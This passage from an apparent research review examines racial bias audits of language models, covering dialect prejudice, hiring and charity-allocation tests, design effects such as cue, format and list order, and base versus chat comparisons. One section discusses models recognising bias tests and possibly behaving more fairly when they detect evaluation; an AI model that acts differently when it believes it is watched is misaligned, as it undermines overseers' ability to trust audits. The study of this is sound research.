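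Sun and colleagues suspected that the chat model was representing "black" and "white" as colours. To test this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, they used activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing prompts into a question that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. The answer shifted towards colour with the chat model's activations and leaned very slightly towards race with the base model's. They infer that a model's training against prejudice takes effect only when the model represents the subject as race.

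If so, making the model more aware of race should reduce the bias, and it did. Training the 8B chat model on 431 examples in which "black" and "white" clearly referred to people reduced the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to about 42%. Stated bias fell too, although after some versions of the training the model failed to answer about one question in six.

The test's weakness is that a model may read "black" and "white" as colours. English has many phrases in which black is bad and white is good, so the model's answers may have nothing to do with how it treats people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. When they used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the chat model gave the biased pairing only 38.5% of the time, which is below chance. Names are the usual cue to race in hiring, so this result counts against applying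 the 91.4% figure to resumes.

The more recent *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) also found little racial bias. Five small chat models chose which of two names better fitted a sentence, such as one about a person filling out taxes. Overall, the models slightly favoured white names, but two of them leaned very slightly the other way, and race affected their choices less than gender, age or the popularity of the name.

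Sun and colleagues' mechanism could still explain the dialect results. A name like DeShawn makes the model represent race, which triggers its training, but a tweet in African American English may call up the stereotypes without making the model represent race. Nobody in these studies looked inside a model to check whether this happens with dialect.

### Training the same model in several ways

Hofmann and colleagues could only compare finished models, but in *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did the post-training themselves, so they knew what had changed. They trained the base version of Llama 3 8B on a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. One version learned from a reward model's scores, and two learned directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. They also tried a longer run, two other preference datasets, Mistral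 7B as the base model, and about 75,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English. They tested each resulting model with Hofmann and colleagues' method.

The covert associations kept the same overall pattern every time, while stated attitudes changed more easily. Preference training changed Llama 3's associations even less when supervised fine-tuning came first, with an average shift in the adjective scores of 0.053 instead of 0.175. These results support the claim that ordinary post-training leaves covert bias in place, and they come from far more than one pair of models.

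Other results fit the view less well. Llama 3 linked African American English to both the most flattering and the most insulting adjectives, and standard English to the neutral ones, so it treated the dialects differently but not in a simply negative way. The results for jobs were closer to the original study, since almost every version linked the dialect to less prestigious work when the tweets differed in meaning. The stated attitudes were more surprising. In every model, the top adjectives for African Americans were unfavourable on average even when the prompt named the group, so the prejudice was not hidden. This measurement is noisy because it relies on the few words that name a racial group, while the dialect test uses thousands of tweets.

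Barnhart and colleagues worked with small models and trained only a small set of added parameters. Meta's chat version of Llama 3, which had much more post-training, came closest to treating flattering and insulting adjectives alike, although it gave nearly all of them a higher probability after standard English. Covert associations may therefore be difficult, but not impossible, to change.

### Newer tests of dialect

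Later studies have mostly found that the prejudice persists. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a mini version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, and all three gave the standard English versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. Each gap is the average difference in scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences, a scale on which 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. When the models saw one tweet at a time, the gap was between 0.59 and 0.69 for "articulation" and below 0.2 for "determination".

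The gaps mostly grew when the models rated both versions side by side, and DeepSeek-V3's grew by an average of 52%. Employers who ask a model to compare candidates would use it in a similar way.

Kondapally and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict Hofmann and colleagues. Labelling each tweet with its dialect did not reduce the models' bias, and in the side-by-side test it increased the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model. The study of German dialects likewise found more bias when prompts named the dialect than when they used it. But Hofmann and colleagues had named a race, not a dialect. Post-training may have taught models to describe Black people favourably without reducing their bias against African American English, in which case the findings could both be right. The models were also rating the tweets rather than the people who wrote them, and calling a tweet unsophisticated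 is closer to a judgement about style than calling its author lazy.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they preferred to continue passages of African American English in standard English, most strongly after constructions such as "ain't nobody". This is evidence that the models still treat the dialect as something to correct, but not that they judge its speakers negatively, which the study did not test. None of these retests of African American English covers a leading commercial model from 2026.

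Removing the bias directly has also proved difficult. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard English version. When the model rated tweets separately, the gap narrowed for some traits, including laziness and incoherence, but widened for others, including intelligence. The gap widened for eight of the twelve traits when the model rated the two versions side by side.

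## The case that the design of the test decides the result

At least six research teams have tested GPT-3.5 for racial bias in hiring, and they disagree about which group it favours. Lippens (2023), in *Computer says 'no'*, had ChatGPT rate fictitious applicants who differed only in their names. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, classes this result as a bias towards advantaged groups. The other five teams' results were mixed.

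| Audit | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to a phone screen | White names, by 2.12 points |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate teachers from 1 to 5 | Minority names |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Score resumes from 1 to 100 | White names for overall rating, nobody for likelihood of hiring |
| Lippens | Rate CVs for a vacancy | Advantaged groups |
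| An, Huang and colleagues | Score resumes from 0 to 100 | Black women over white men, white men over Black men |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Pick one of four names, or set a salary | White names when picking, often Black men when setting salaries |

The fourth reading of the evidence attributes this disagreement to the design of the tests. On this reading, a racial gap depends on both the model and the test. Changing the cue, the question or the order of the candidates may shrink, eliminate or reverse the gap. If so, an employer could learn little from a published audit about how the same model would behave in the employer's own software.

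The audit format alone cannot explain the differences in the table. Gaebler's team, Armstrong's team and Lippens all had GPT-3.5 rate one applicant at a time, but they got opposite results. Their audits used different jobs, names and instructions, and possibly different versions of the model. Some of the disagreement also comes from how people summarise the results. Lukk counts the audit by Armstrong's team as evidence of bias against minorities, although race had no significant effect when the team asked the model how likely it was to interview or hire an applicant.

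A single set of ratings can support opposite conclusions, depending on the cut-off. Gaebler and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants in their sample, before changing any names. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants with a cut-off of 5, but less often with a cut-off of 4. An auditor who tried only one cut-off would have reported a gap in only one direction. However, the estimates are imprecise, and the applicants may have differed in their qualifications.

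### Rating, ranking and sharing out money

Lukk isolated the effect of the format by varying it while keeping the models and the requests for charity the same. The test covered 14 models from seven developers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with rent, medical costs or education, using 1.3 million GoFundMe campaigns as a guide. Some people in the appeals had been laid off, for example, while others had quit or been fired for drinking. Each appeal had a version for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, making 600 in total, and only the name signalled the person's group.

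The models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several people. The table compares each minority group with white claimants.

| | Rated alone | Ranked side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 points higher | no detectable difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 points higher | 0.044 positions lower (could be chance) |
| Asian | 0.05 points higher | 0.067 positions lower |

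The same models therefore favoured Asian claimants in one format and disfavoured them in another. For Black claimants, the advantage disappeared in the rankings but did not reverse. The effects are also small, as a loss of 0.067 positions amounts to dropping one place in about every 15 rankings. Lukk's result shows that format can change the direction of a small gap, but it does not explain why some teams found that GPT-3.5 favoured white names over Black names and others found the opposite.

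Lukk also varied how obvious the comparison was. In a transparent bundle, the model saw the same story several times under names from different groups. In a disguised bundle, each name came with a different story, and the pairing changed from one bundle to the next. Statisticians call such an arrangement a Latin square. With four stories about unpaid rent, it could look like this:

| | Story A | Story B | Story C | Story D |
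|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| Bundle 2 | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| Bundle 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| Bundle 4 | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

Every group tells story A once across the four bundles, so if a model favors that story as the most moving, the preference cancels out. No single bundle looks like a test of racial bias.

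In transparent bundles that varied race, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. The average gap between white claimants and another group was $36. In disguised bundles, the typical model split the money evenly only 2% of the time, and the average gap rose to $121, or about 5% of the $2,500 each of four people would get from an even split. Lukk concludes that audits with identical applications understate the disparities the same models produce in more natural comparisons.

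That conclusion may be too strong, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction. Random variation then adds to the average instead of cancelling out. If a model has no bias and its estimated gap has a standard error of $s$, the expected size of the gap is

$$s\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8s,$$

so a standard error of $150 would produce an average gap of about $120 by itself. Transparent bundles have almost no such variation, because the models split the money evenly. Some of the increase from $36 to $121 could therefore be noise. Race also mattered much less than the reason for needing help. People who had lost out through no fault of their own received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused the problem.

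### Does the reversal occur in hiring?

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the difference between ratings and rankings also appears in hiring, lending and medical triage. They added the 40 names Lukk had used to 12 resumes, 12 credit files and 12 emergency cases. Five recent models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judged them with a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, and a ranking of four candidates. The models answered 40,726 requests in total.

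The researchers chose their main comparison before collecting data, so they could not pick the most striking of many comparisons to report. They compared the gap between Black and white names in hiring ratings with the same gap in hiring rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.17. This gives no sign of a reversal, but the interval includes one as large as Lukk's.

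They had also planned 36 comparisons, covering three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and women). To allow for so many tests, they used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms, as Kline and colleagues did with their companies. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position $k$, that satisfies

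$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{36} \times 0.05.$$

That result and all those before it count as significant. None of the 36 did.

The ratings still leaned towards Black names, by 0.047 points in hiring and 0.045 in lending, about half of Lukk's 0.09. Each estimate's interval excludes zero when taken alone, and four of the five models leaned this way in hiring. The lending estimate is about three times its standard error, which would be convincing in a study with only one comparison. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage here. In triage the difference was almost exactly zero.

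### How much a null result rules out

When researchers find no significant gap, the model may be fair or the test may be too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked the strength of their test by adding disparities of known size to the triage rankings and seeing whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
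| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected gaps of 0.25 or more. It estimated the size of smaller gaps roughly correctly but could not distinguish them from zero, and the disputed effects are small.

Their second check, an equivalence test, is more informative. With an ordinary significance test, a researcher checks whether the data are compatible with no gap. With an equivalence test, the researcher picks a margin and checks whether the data exclude a gap that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the test succeeds if

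$$|\text{estimated gap}| + 1.645 \times \text{standard error} < \text{margin}.$$

For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 positions, the largest ranking penalty that Lukk had found. Their first 150 hiring bundles could exclude only gaps above 0.174 positions, so they added 600 more. This brought the estimated gap to 0.008 positions and the standard error to 0.027. The upper bound is then $0.008 + 1.645 \times 0.027 \approx 0.052$, which is below the 0.067 margin. For hiring rankings, the data therefore exclude a Black–white gap as large as the one Lukk reported for Asian claimants.

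The study did not add bundles for lending or triage. Those rankings had a good chance of detecting only gaps of at least 0.132 positions for lending and 0.232 for triage, both well above the margin. The study would probably have missed a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's against loan applicants or emergency patients.

The hiring result is also narrow. The researchers disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing their first estimate. They compared Black and white names, but the margin came from a penalty against Asian claimants, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. For hiring ratings, the bound is 0.084 points and the margin is 0.090, so the data rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's but not one almost as large.

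When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original charity appeals to their five models, the ratings again leaned towards Black claimants and the rankings leaned against Asian claimants. Either result could be due to chance. If the reversal is real, it may depend on the charity appeals. It may also depend on making models choose a strict order, because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties.

### When a model recognises the test

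Lukk offers three possible explanations for the even splits. The models may have detected that they were being tested for bias and shown less of it than they would in actual use. The prompts may have resembled bias tests in the training data, so that the models gave a learned response without identifying the prompts' purpose. Or the models may have correctly treated identical requests equally.

Vohra and Ravikiran had a useful control for these explanations. In some rankings, the four candidates had the same application and names from the same group and differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In others, the applications differed but all the names came from one group. Afterwards, the researchers showed each model the request it had received and asked what the request was for, first with a list of options and then as an open question.

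| Candidates in the ranking | Ranked equal | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

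The models gave ties between candidates with different hobbies just as often as between candidates of different races, which weakens Lukk's suggestion that even splits are specific to race and gender. Lukk had compared names with reasons for needing money, but a sensible model would respond to the reasons and ignore the names, because only the reasons are relevant to the decision. However, the models also called the hobby comparison a fairness test. Whenever the applications were identical, they both recognised a test and gave a tie, so the study cannot show whether one caused the other.

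The list of options also made the models seem more aware than they were. They picked "fairness test" for about three-quarters of the rankings where everyone belonged to the same group. When they described the purpose in their own words, they almost never mentioned fairness, either for these rankings or for the disguised ones. Disguising a test therefore seems to work, and a researcher who asks "was this a bias test?" will get too many yeses.

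Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found more direct evidence that test-like prompts change a model's answers, though only for gender. They gave six downloadable models sentences about people with features such as long hair or a moustache, and recorded the probability of "he", "she" and "they". They then reworded the prompts to mention gender or to add an instruction of the kind found in benchmarks. They measured the change as

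$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} |P_1(g) - P_2(g)|,$$

where $g$ runs over the three pronouns. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves to other pronouns. For most of the models it averaged about 0.5. The probability tended to move from "he" to "they", which is the direction in which a developer trying to reduce bias would push. Asking for a "gendered pronoun" is also a somewhat different question from asking for a word, so not all of the change need come from the model's having learned how to behave in tests.

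### Order and wording

The largest effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured came from the order in which candidates were listed. In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect for any racial or gender group was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference could be due to chance, so list position mattered about as much as group membership, and perhaps more.

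Auditors who do not balance the order of the names can mistake this effect for racial bias. If white names came first in half of the rankings and Black names never did, a first-place advantage of 0.11 positions would give white names an average gain of $0.5 \times 0.11 = 0.055$ positions, even if the model's rankings did not depend on race. That is nearly as large as Lukk's penalty for Asian claimants. An employer could randomise the order so that the effect favoured no group, but some applicants would still get an undeserved advantage.

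Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made this kind of mistake themselves. When they repeated part of the hiring test with reworded instructions, one version seemed to lower Black candidates' ratings by 0.32 points. The cause was that Black names had been assigned to weaker resumes in that part of the study. With the original instructions, those resumes averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the resumes with white names. When they compared the same resumes, the effect of the new wording was −0.01.

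*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) found that wording affects models' answers in stereotype benchmarks. The researchers asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements, phrasing the question in five ways that meant the same thing. In 17.1% of cases, a model's answer changed at least once. Much of this was ordinary inconsistency. With three wordings, 10.5% of the answers changed, but 6.3% changed when the researchers repeated the identical question three times.

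The two findings are compatible. Gan and colleagues measured how often a model agrees with a stereotype, so any wording that makes the model more likely to agree raises the score. In a correspondence audit, which compares matched applications, the same wording would raise the ratings of Black and white applicants equally, so the gap would not change. These audits should therefore be less sensitive to wording than stereotype benchmarks.

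### Names, labels, conversations and dialect

The choice of cue probably matters more than the format. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts on GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In the prompts, users asked for advice, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race.

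The researchers signalled race in four ways: a note with the user's first name, a note stating the user's race, a past conversation with a person of that race, and the question rewritten in African American English. For each prompt, they calculated how much each cue changed the answer compared with no cue. They then correlated these changes between pairs of cues for the same group, to check whether both cues changed the same answers in the same direction. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

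| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Past conversations from two different collections | 0.92 |
| Names and stated race | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other kinds of cue | about 0.70 |
| Dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.99 between name lists does not establish that names are a reliable way to measure racial bias, even though the lists had few names in common. The correlation between Black names and white names was also about 0.99, so most of what the lists agree on must be the effect of adding a note with any name at all. Two lists could agree almost perfectly on that effect and still disagree on the small remaining difference between Black and white users, which is what an audit is meant to measure.

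The differences between groups were unstable. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic that Tonneau and colleagues examined, at least one cue showed Black users getting higher outcomes than white users while another showed the opposite, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. An auditor who used only one cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues about 32% of the time. Names rarely gave a different result from the majority, but dialect did so in six of the nine combinations.

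The cues also differed in how clearly they conveyed race. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for the user's race, it answered "Black" 99% of the time if a note had stated that the user was Black. It gave that answer 9% to 36% of the time for Black names, depending on the list of names, and about 10% of the time for dialect. An audit that uses names may find a small gap partly because the model often does not connect the name with a race.

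Dialect can change a model's answers even when the model does not connect it with race. OLMo 2 never identified a writer of African American English as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of either other model. This could be the hidden prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues describe, or a response to sentence structure. The rewritten prompts had a lower reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. Either way, people who write in African American English would get different advice. But the fix depends on the cause, because training a model to ignore race may do nothing about a bias against informal English.

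Whether such results support this view depends on what a reader thinks an audit should measure. If "the model's racial bias" is a single quantity, names and dialect give conflicting measurements of it. But the model may treat Black-sounding names well and African American English badly, in which case both measurements are correct. Tonneau and colleagues lean towards the second interpretation and describe apparent race effects as responses to particular signals.

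### Single names and random variation

In their audit of pain management, Young and Matthews found no racial difference that survived correction across the whole study, although a few in favour of Black patients survived correction within individual models. They also show how easily a small test could have produced a false finding. In the first part of the study, four models assessed six patients with acute pain, using two names for each sex in each racial group. One model, Gemma 3 12B, rated every other group's pain slightly higher than that of white men, which looked like a general preference for minority patients and women.

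The pattern came almost entirely from one white man's name. The other groups' pain ratings were 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on a scale from 0 to 10, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported a bias against white men. They had too few responses to confirm that the name itself was responsible, and they present this as a hypothesis.

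Models also often change their answers when the question stays the same. Young and Matthews asked Gemma the same question again with a different random seed, the number that determines its random choices. Its decision on whether to prescribe a strong opioid changed 17.9% of the time. When they also changed the patient's stated race or sex, the decision changed 19.3% of the time. Reporting only the second figure would make the model look far more responsive to race and sex than it was.

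The design of a test can also hide a bias. In a pilot, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, such as "9/10". Two of the four models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61% of their answers. A model that copies the number is not assessing the pain, so the pilot could not have found a racial gap in pain ratings, however prejudiced the model was. The researchers removed the ratings before the main tests.

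The second part used 50 cases written by a clinician and a wider range of models. The null result for pain ratings is firm, because the data exclude any difference larger than about a quarter of a point. For the decision to offer an opioid, the data are compatible with a difference as large as 16 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to patients.

Differences between models were much larger than differences between patients. For white men, Llama 3.2 3B recommended the high opioid dose in 93% of its answers and Gemma 3 12B in 6%. A copy of Gemma that ran at higher numerical precision on another company's servers recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than the copy on the researchers' own computer. An audit of one installation may therefore not apply to another installation of the same model.

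### How much the design can explain

The evidence supports a moderate version of this view. When a gap is small, details such as the cue, the cut-off or a single unusual name can reverse it. Many gaps in recent audits are that small.

But the design of the test cannot explain everything, because models differ even on the same test. When Gao and colleagues used the same resumes, names and instructions throughout, GPT-3.5 favoured white names and Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names. That difference must come from the models or the way their providers run them. Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* is also weaker evidence for the role of design than its title suggests. They changed the format, the instructions and the way the model returned its answer, and found almost no racial gap each time. If the design usually decided the result, some of these changes should have produced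 a clear bias.

Small average effects also do not show that a model is safe to use. Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race only with names and used short prompts. A model that treats names evenly may still react to dialect, and longer, more realistic prompts may reveal gaps that short ones miss. Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. If a model favoured Black applicants for nursing jobs and white applicants for engineering jobs, its overall gap could be zero even though it discriminated in both. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 resumes, so they could not have examined many kinds of job.

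### What a sound audit needs

An auditor should test the decision that the employer will actually hand over to the model. If the employer's software ranks candidates in groups of ten, a test that has the model rate them one at a time is a poor substitute. For the cues that signal a person's race or religion, Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several that real users would give and reporting a separate result for each, because an average across names and dialect would describe neither. The test also needs many names for each group.

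A test can cover more conditions without using more questions. Gan and colleagues compared ways of allocating 200 questions per model. When all 200 used the same prompt, the bias score differed from the average over the full set of 360 prompts by 10.6 percentage points. When they spread the questions at random over the full set, the error fell to 1.9 points.

The audit also has to be large enough. For matched pairs with yes-or-no decisions, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size $\Delta$ needs roughly

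$$n \approx d\left(\frac{2.8}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

pairs, where $d$ is the share of pairs that receive different decisions. GPT-3.5 gave different decisions in about 6% of Gao and colleagues' pairs. At that rate, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes about 4,700 pairs, and detecting half a point takes about 19,000.

Controls help an auditor check whether a result has another explanation. Repeating identical prompts measures how often the model's answer changes by chance, and comparing names within one racial group measures how much individual names matter. Planting disparities tests what the analysis can detect. The auditor should balance the order of candidates and check that every group has equally strong applications, including in any smaller test added later. Choosing the main comparison and equivalence margin in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Young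 and Matthews add that employers and hospitals should test the exact configuration they plan to use, which means repeating the audit when the provider, settings or model version changes.

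## Does post-training cause the change? Base models compared with their chat versions

Many audits of later chat models find a small preference for Black applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues, for example, tested seven such models on hiring. Wherever race changed decisions without the models citing it as a reason, the change favoured Black candidates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The usual explanation is that models learn prejudice against Black people in pretraining and that post-training overcorrects for it. Several research teams have tested this by measuring the same models before and after post-training, or at several points during it.

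### Human feedback and law-school admissions

An early test of this kind came from Anthropic. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, varied how much training on human feedback a model received. They wrote a prompt in which a law professor with limited places asks whether to admit a student to a class. The prompt gave the student's race, sex, entrance-exam score and college grades, which came from a survey of 27,000 American law students in the 1990s. The researchers switched the race between Black and white and calculated the average difference in the probability of a yes:

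$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{white})\big].$$

They tested each model after 50 and 100 steps of training, and then every 100 steps up to 1,000, where a step is one round of adjustments to the network. They also used three versions of the prompt. The first contained only the question. The second added a request to make sure that the recommendation did not depend on race or gender. The third also required the model to reason about how to avoid discrimination before it answered. The table gives the results for the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network).

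| Prompt | After 50 steps | Equal treatment reached | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | about 15 points against Black students | never | about 3 points against, at 800 steps |
| With a request to ignore race | 15 points against | about 600 steps | 10 points in favour, at 1,000 steps |
| With the request and reasoning | about 5 points against | about 200 steps | 7 points in favour, at 800 steps |

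More training moved the model's decisions towards Black students with every version of the prompt. The model's size, pretraining and feedback data stayed the same, so the shift is good evidence that human feedback can change how a model treats race. But the model came to favour Black students only when the prompt told it to ignore race, so it seems to have learned to treat a request for fairness as a reason to help the group that usually suffers discrimination. A general preference for Black students should have appeared without that request too.

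Ganguli and colleagues did not test a base model, so the original 15-point penalty could have come from pretraining or from the first 50 steps. After 800 steps, a model with 52 billion parameters was still about 15 points less likely to admit Black students when given only the question, while smaller models showed almost no gap. The researchers do not report how much grades and exam scores affected the answers, so the smaller models may have been fair, or they may have made little use of any of the details.

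### Ten chat models and their base versions

Wang, Shen and Thaler made the most direct comparison. They tested 20 chat models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine base models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. The nine base models correspond to ten of the chat models, because two Qwen chat models share the same base. Each model made 70,800 choices between two resumes, 400 in each of 177 occupations that together cover nearly half of American employment.

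The researchers drew the candidates' education, experience and skills from government data on what each occupation requires, and had GPT-4o write the job descriptions on the resumes. To find out what post-training changed, they pooled the ten pairs of models and let the weights on race and on each qualification differ between base and chat versions:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{select } i)}{P(\text{select } j)} = (\beta + \gamma C)\,\Delta\text{race} + (\delta + \eta C)\,\Delta\text{qualifications} + \dots$$

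$C$ is 1 for a chat model and 0 for a base model, so the weight on race is $\beta$ in the base models and $\beta + \gamma$ in the chat models. Post-training added $\gamma$. A positive weight favours Black candidates.

| | Base models | Added by post-training | Chat models | Chat weight ÷ base weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black rather than white | 0.019 | 0.077 | 0.096 | 5.1 |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.097 | 4.5 |
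| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.306 | 0.399 | 4.3 |
| General skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.230 | 0.304 | 4.1 |
| Grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.354 | 0.496 | 3.5 |
| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.207 | 0.295 | 3.4 |

Wang and colleagues report that post-training amplified the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, an increase of 0.0773 on a starting weight of 0.0187. The percentage is large mainly because the starting weight was small. In a choice between two equally qualified candidates, a weight of 0.019 means the Black candidate wins about 50.5% of the time, and a weight of 0.096 raises this to 52.4%.

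The base models' result fits poorly with the usual explanation, that post-training overcorrected a prejudice against Black people. If it had, the base models should have favoured white candidates, but on average they very slightly favoured Black ones. The 95% confidence interval for their weight runs from about 0.010 to 0.027. The researchers repeated the analysis with two more flexible statistical methods and got 0.010 and 0.004, so the true figure may be close to zero, but none of the three methods showed a preference for white candidates.

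These base models may differ from those of GPT-3's time. Developers released them in 2024 and 2025, and had already trained some of them, such as Olmo 3, on helpful answers during mid-training. The models may therefore have lost a prejudice before anyone tested them. Or they may have had a prejudice that the test could not detect, because their choices depended so little on anything in the resumes.

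### How much of the rise is about race?

Wang and colleagues measured how well race, qualifications and the other details together predicted the models' choices, on a scale from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction). The score was about 0 for the base models, which means they chose almost at random, and 0.29 for the 20 chat models.

This affects how to read the 413%. Suppose that a model values race by an amount $b$ and qualifications by an amount $c$, and that $\tau$ stands for how random its choices are. Then

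$$\log \frac{P(\text{select } i)}{P(\text{select } j)} = \frac{1}{\tau}\big(b\,\Delta\text{race} + c\,\Delta\text{qualifications}\big).$$

A researcher who sees only the choices can estimate $b/\tau$ and $c/\tau$ but not $b$ or $c$. If post-training cut $\tau$ to a quarter of its value and changed nothing else, every estimated weight would quadruple. The estimated advantage of Black candidates would rise by 300%, even though the weight on race relative to the other weights would be unchanged.

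Much of the reported rise in the weight on race looks like an effect of greater consistency. The weights on qualifications became 3.4 to 4.5 times as large (a rise of 235% to 352%), while the weight on race became 5.1 times as large. Relative to qualifications, the weight on race therefore grew by a factor of $5.1/4.5 \approx 1.1$ to $5.1/3.4 \approx 1.5$. If it had grown 3.9-fold, the average for qualifications, it would have reached 0.074, which accounts for about 70% of the rise. Greater consistency does not explain the remaining 0.022 or so.

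In the base models, being Black helped as much as 10.5 extra months of education, and in their chat versions it helped as much as 12 months. Measured in work experience, the advantage rose from 2.4 months to 2.9.

Even this modest increase is uncertain. The base models' weight on race is so imprecise that the true growth could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5-fold to more than 9-fold, so the weight on race may have grown at the same rate as the weights on qualifications or more than twice as fast. Across all 20 chat models, unlike in the matched pairs, the weight on race grew less than the weights on qualifications. It is 4.2 times the base models' figure, while the weights on education, work experience and technology skills are each more than five times the base models' figures. This comparison is less reliable because half of those chat models have no base version in the study.

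If post-training mostly made the models respond more to everything on the page, including race, then removing material about race from the training data would do little to change the result. The cause may not matter to an employer, since either way a chat model picks the Black candidate in a close contest slightly more often than its base version would. Nor does it help a rejected white applicant that the model also responds more to the rest of the resume.

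### What the training data and activations show

The effect of skills on the chat models' selections also fits this account. Better general skills helped a candidate more if the candidate was Black. An increase of one standard deviation in skills added 0.17 to the log odds that a chat model would select a white man with no disability, and 0.28, or 63% more, for an otherwise identical Black man. Wang and colleagues show that post-training greatly increased this difference in absolute terms but hardly changed it in proportion, since skills already helped Black candidates 58% more in the base models.

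One pattern did appear only after post-training. The advantage for Black candidates was about half as large among those with no work experience as among the rest (0.063 against 0.116), while in the base models work experience made no difference to it. The researchers see a parallel with employers who assume the worst about a group when they lack information. But across all 20 chat models, the effect was much smaller and could be due to chance.

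Wang and colleagues looked for a cause in Olmo 3's safety training examples. They had a language model classify each conversation, and people who checked samples agreed with it at least 98% of the time. Race came up in 5.1% of the conversations, gender in 5.8% and disability in 4.6%. The gap between race and disability was wider in conversations that argued for a group's equality, where disability appeared 40% less often than race. In the hiring test, the chat models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones, so the groups with more supportive training examples did better.

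This is weak evidence that the examples are the cause. It compares only three groups, and nobody retrained the model without the examples. The match also holds only if we ignore the change in randomness. Post-training made the penalty on disabled candidates 2.5 times as large, but it increased the weight on every qualification by a larger factor, so the penalty shrank relative to qualifications. By that measure, post-training helped disabled candidates more than Black candidates, even though disabled candidates had fewer supportive examples.

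Wang and colleagues also looked inside Olmo 3 32B. They began with two candidates labelled as white men without disabilities, changed the label of the candidate listed first to Black, and recorded how the activations changed at each layer. They then measured how far the change pushed the model towards answering "1" and away from "2":

$$(\mathbf{h}_{\text{Black}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{white}}) \cdot (\mathbf{u}_1 - \mathbf{u}_2).$$

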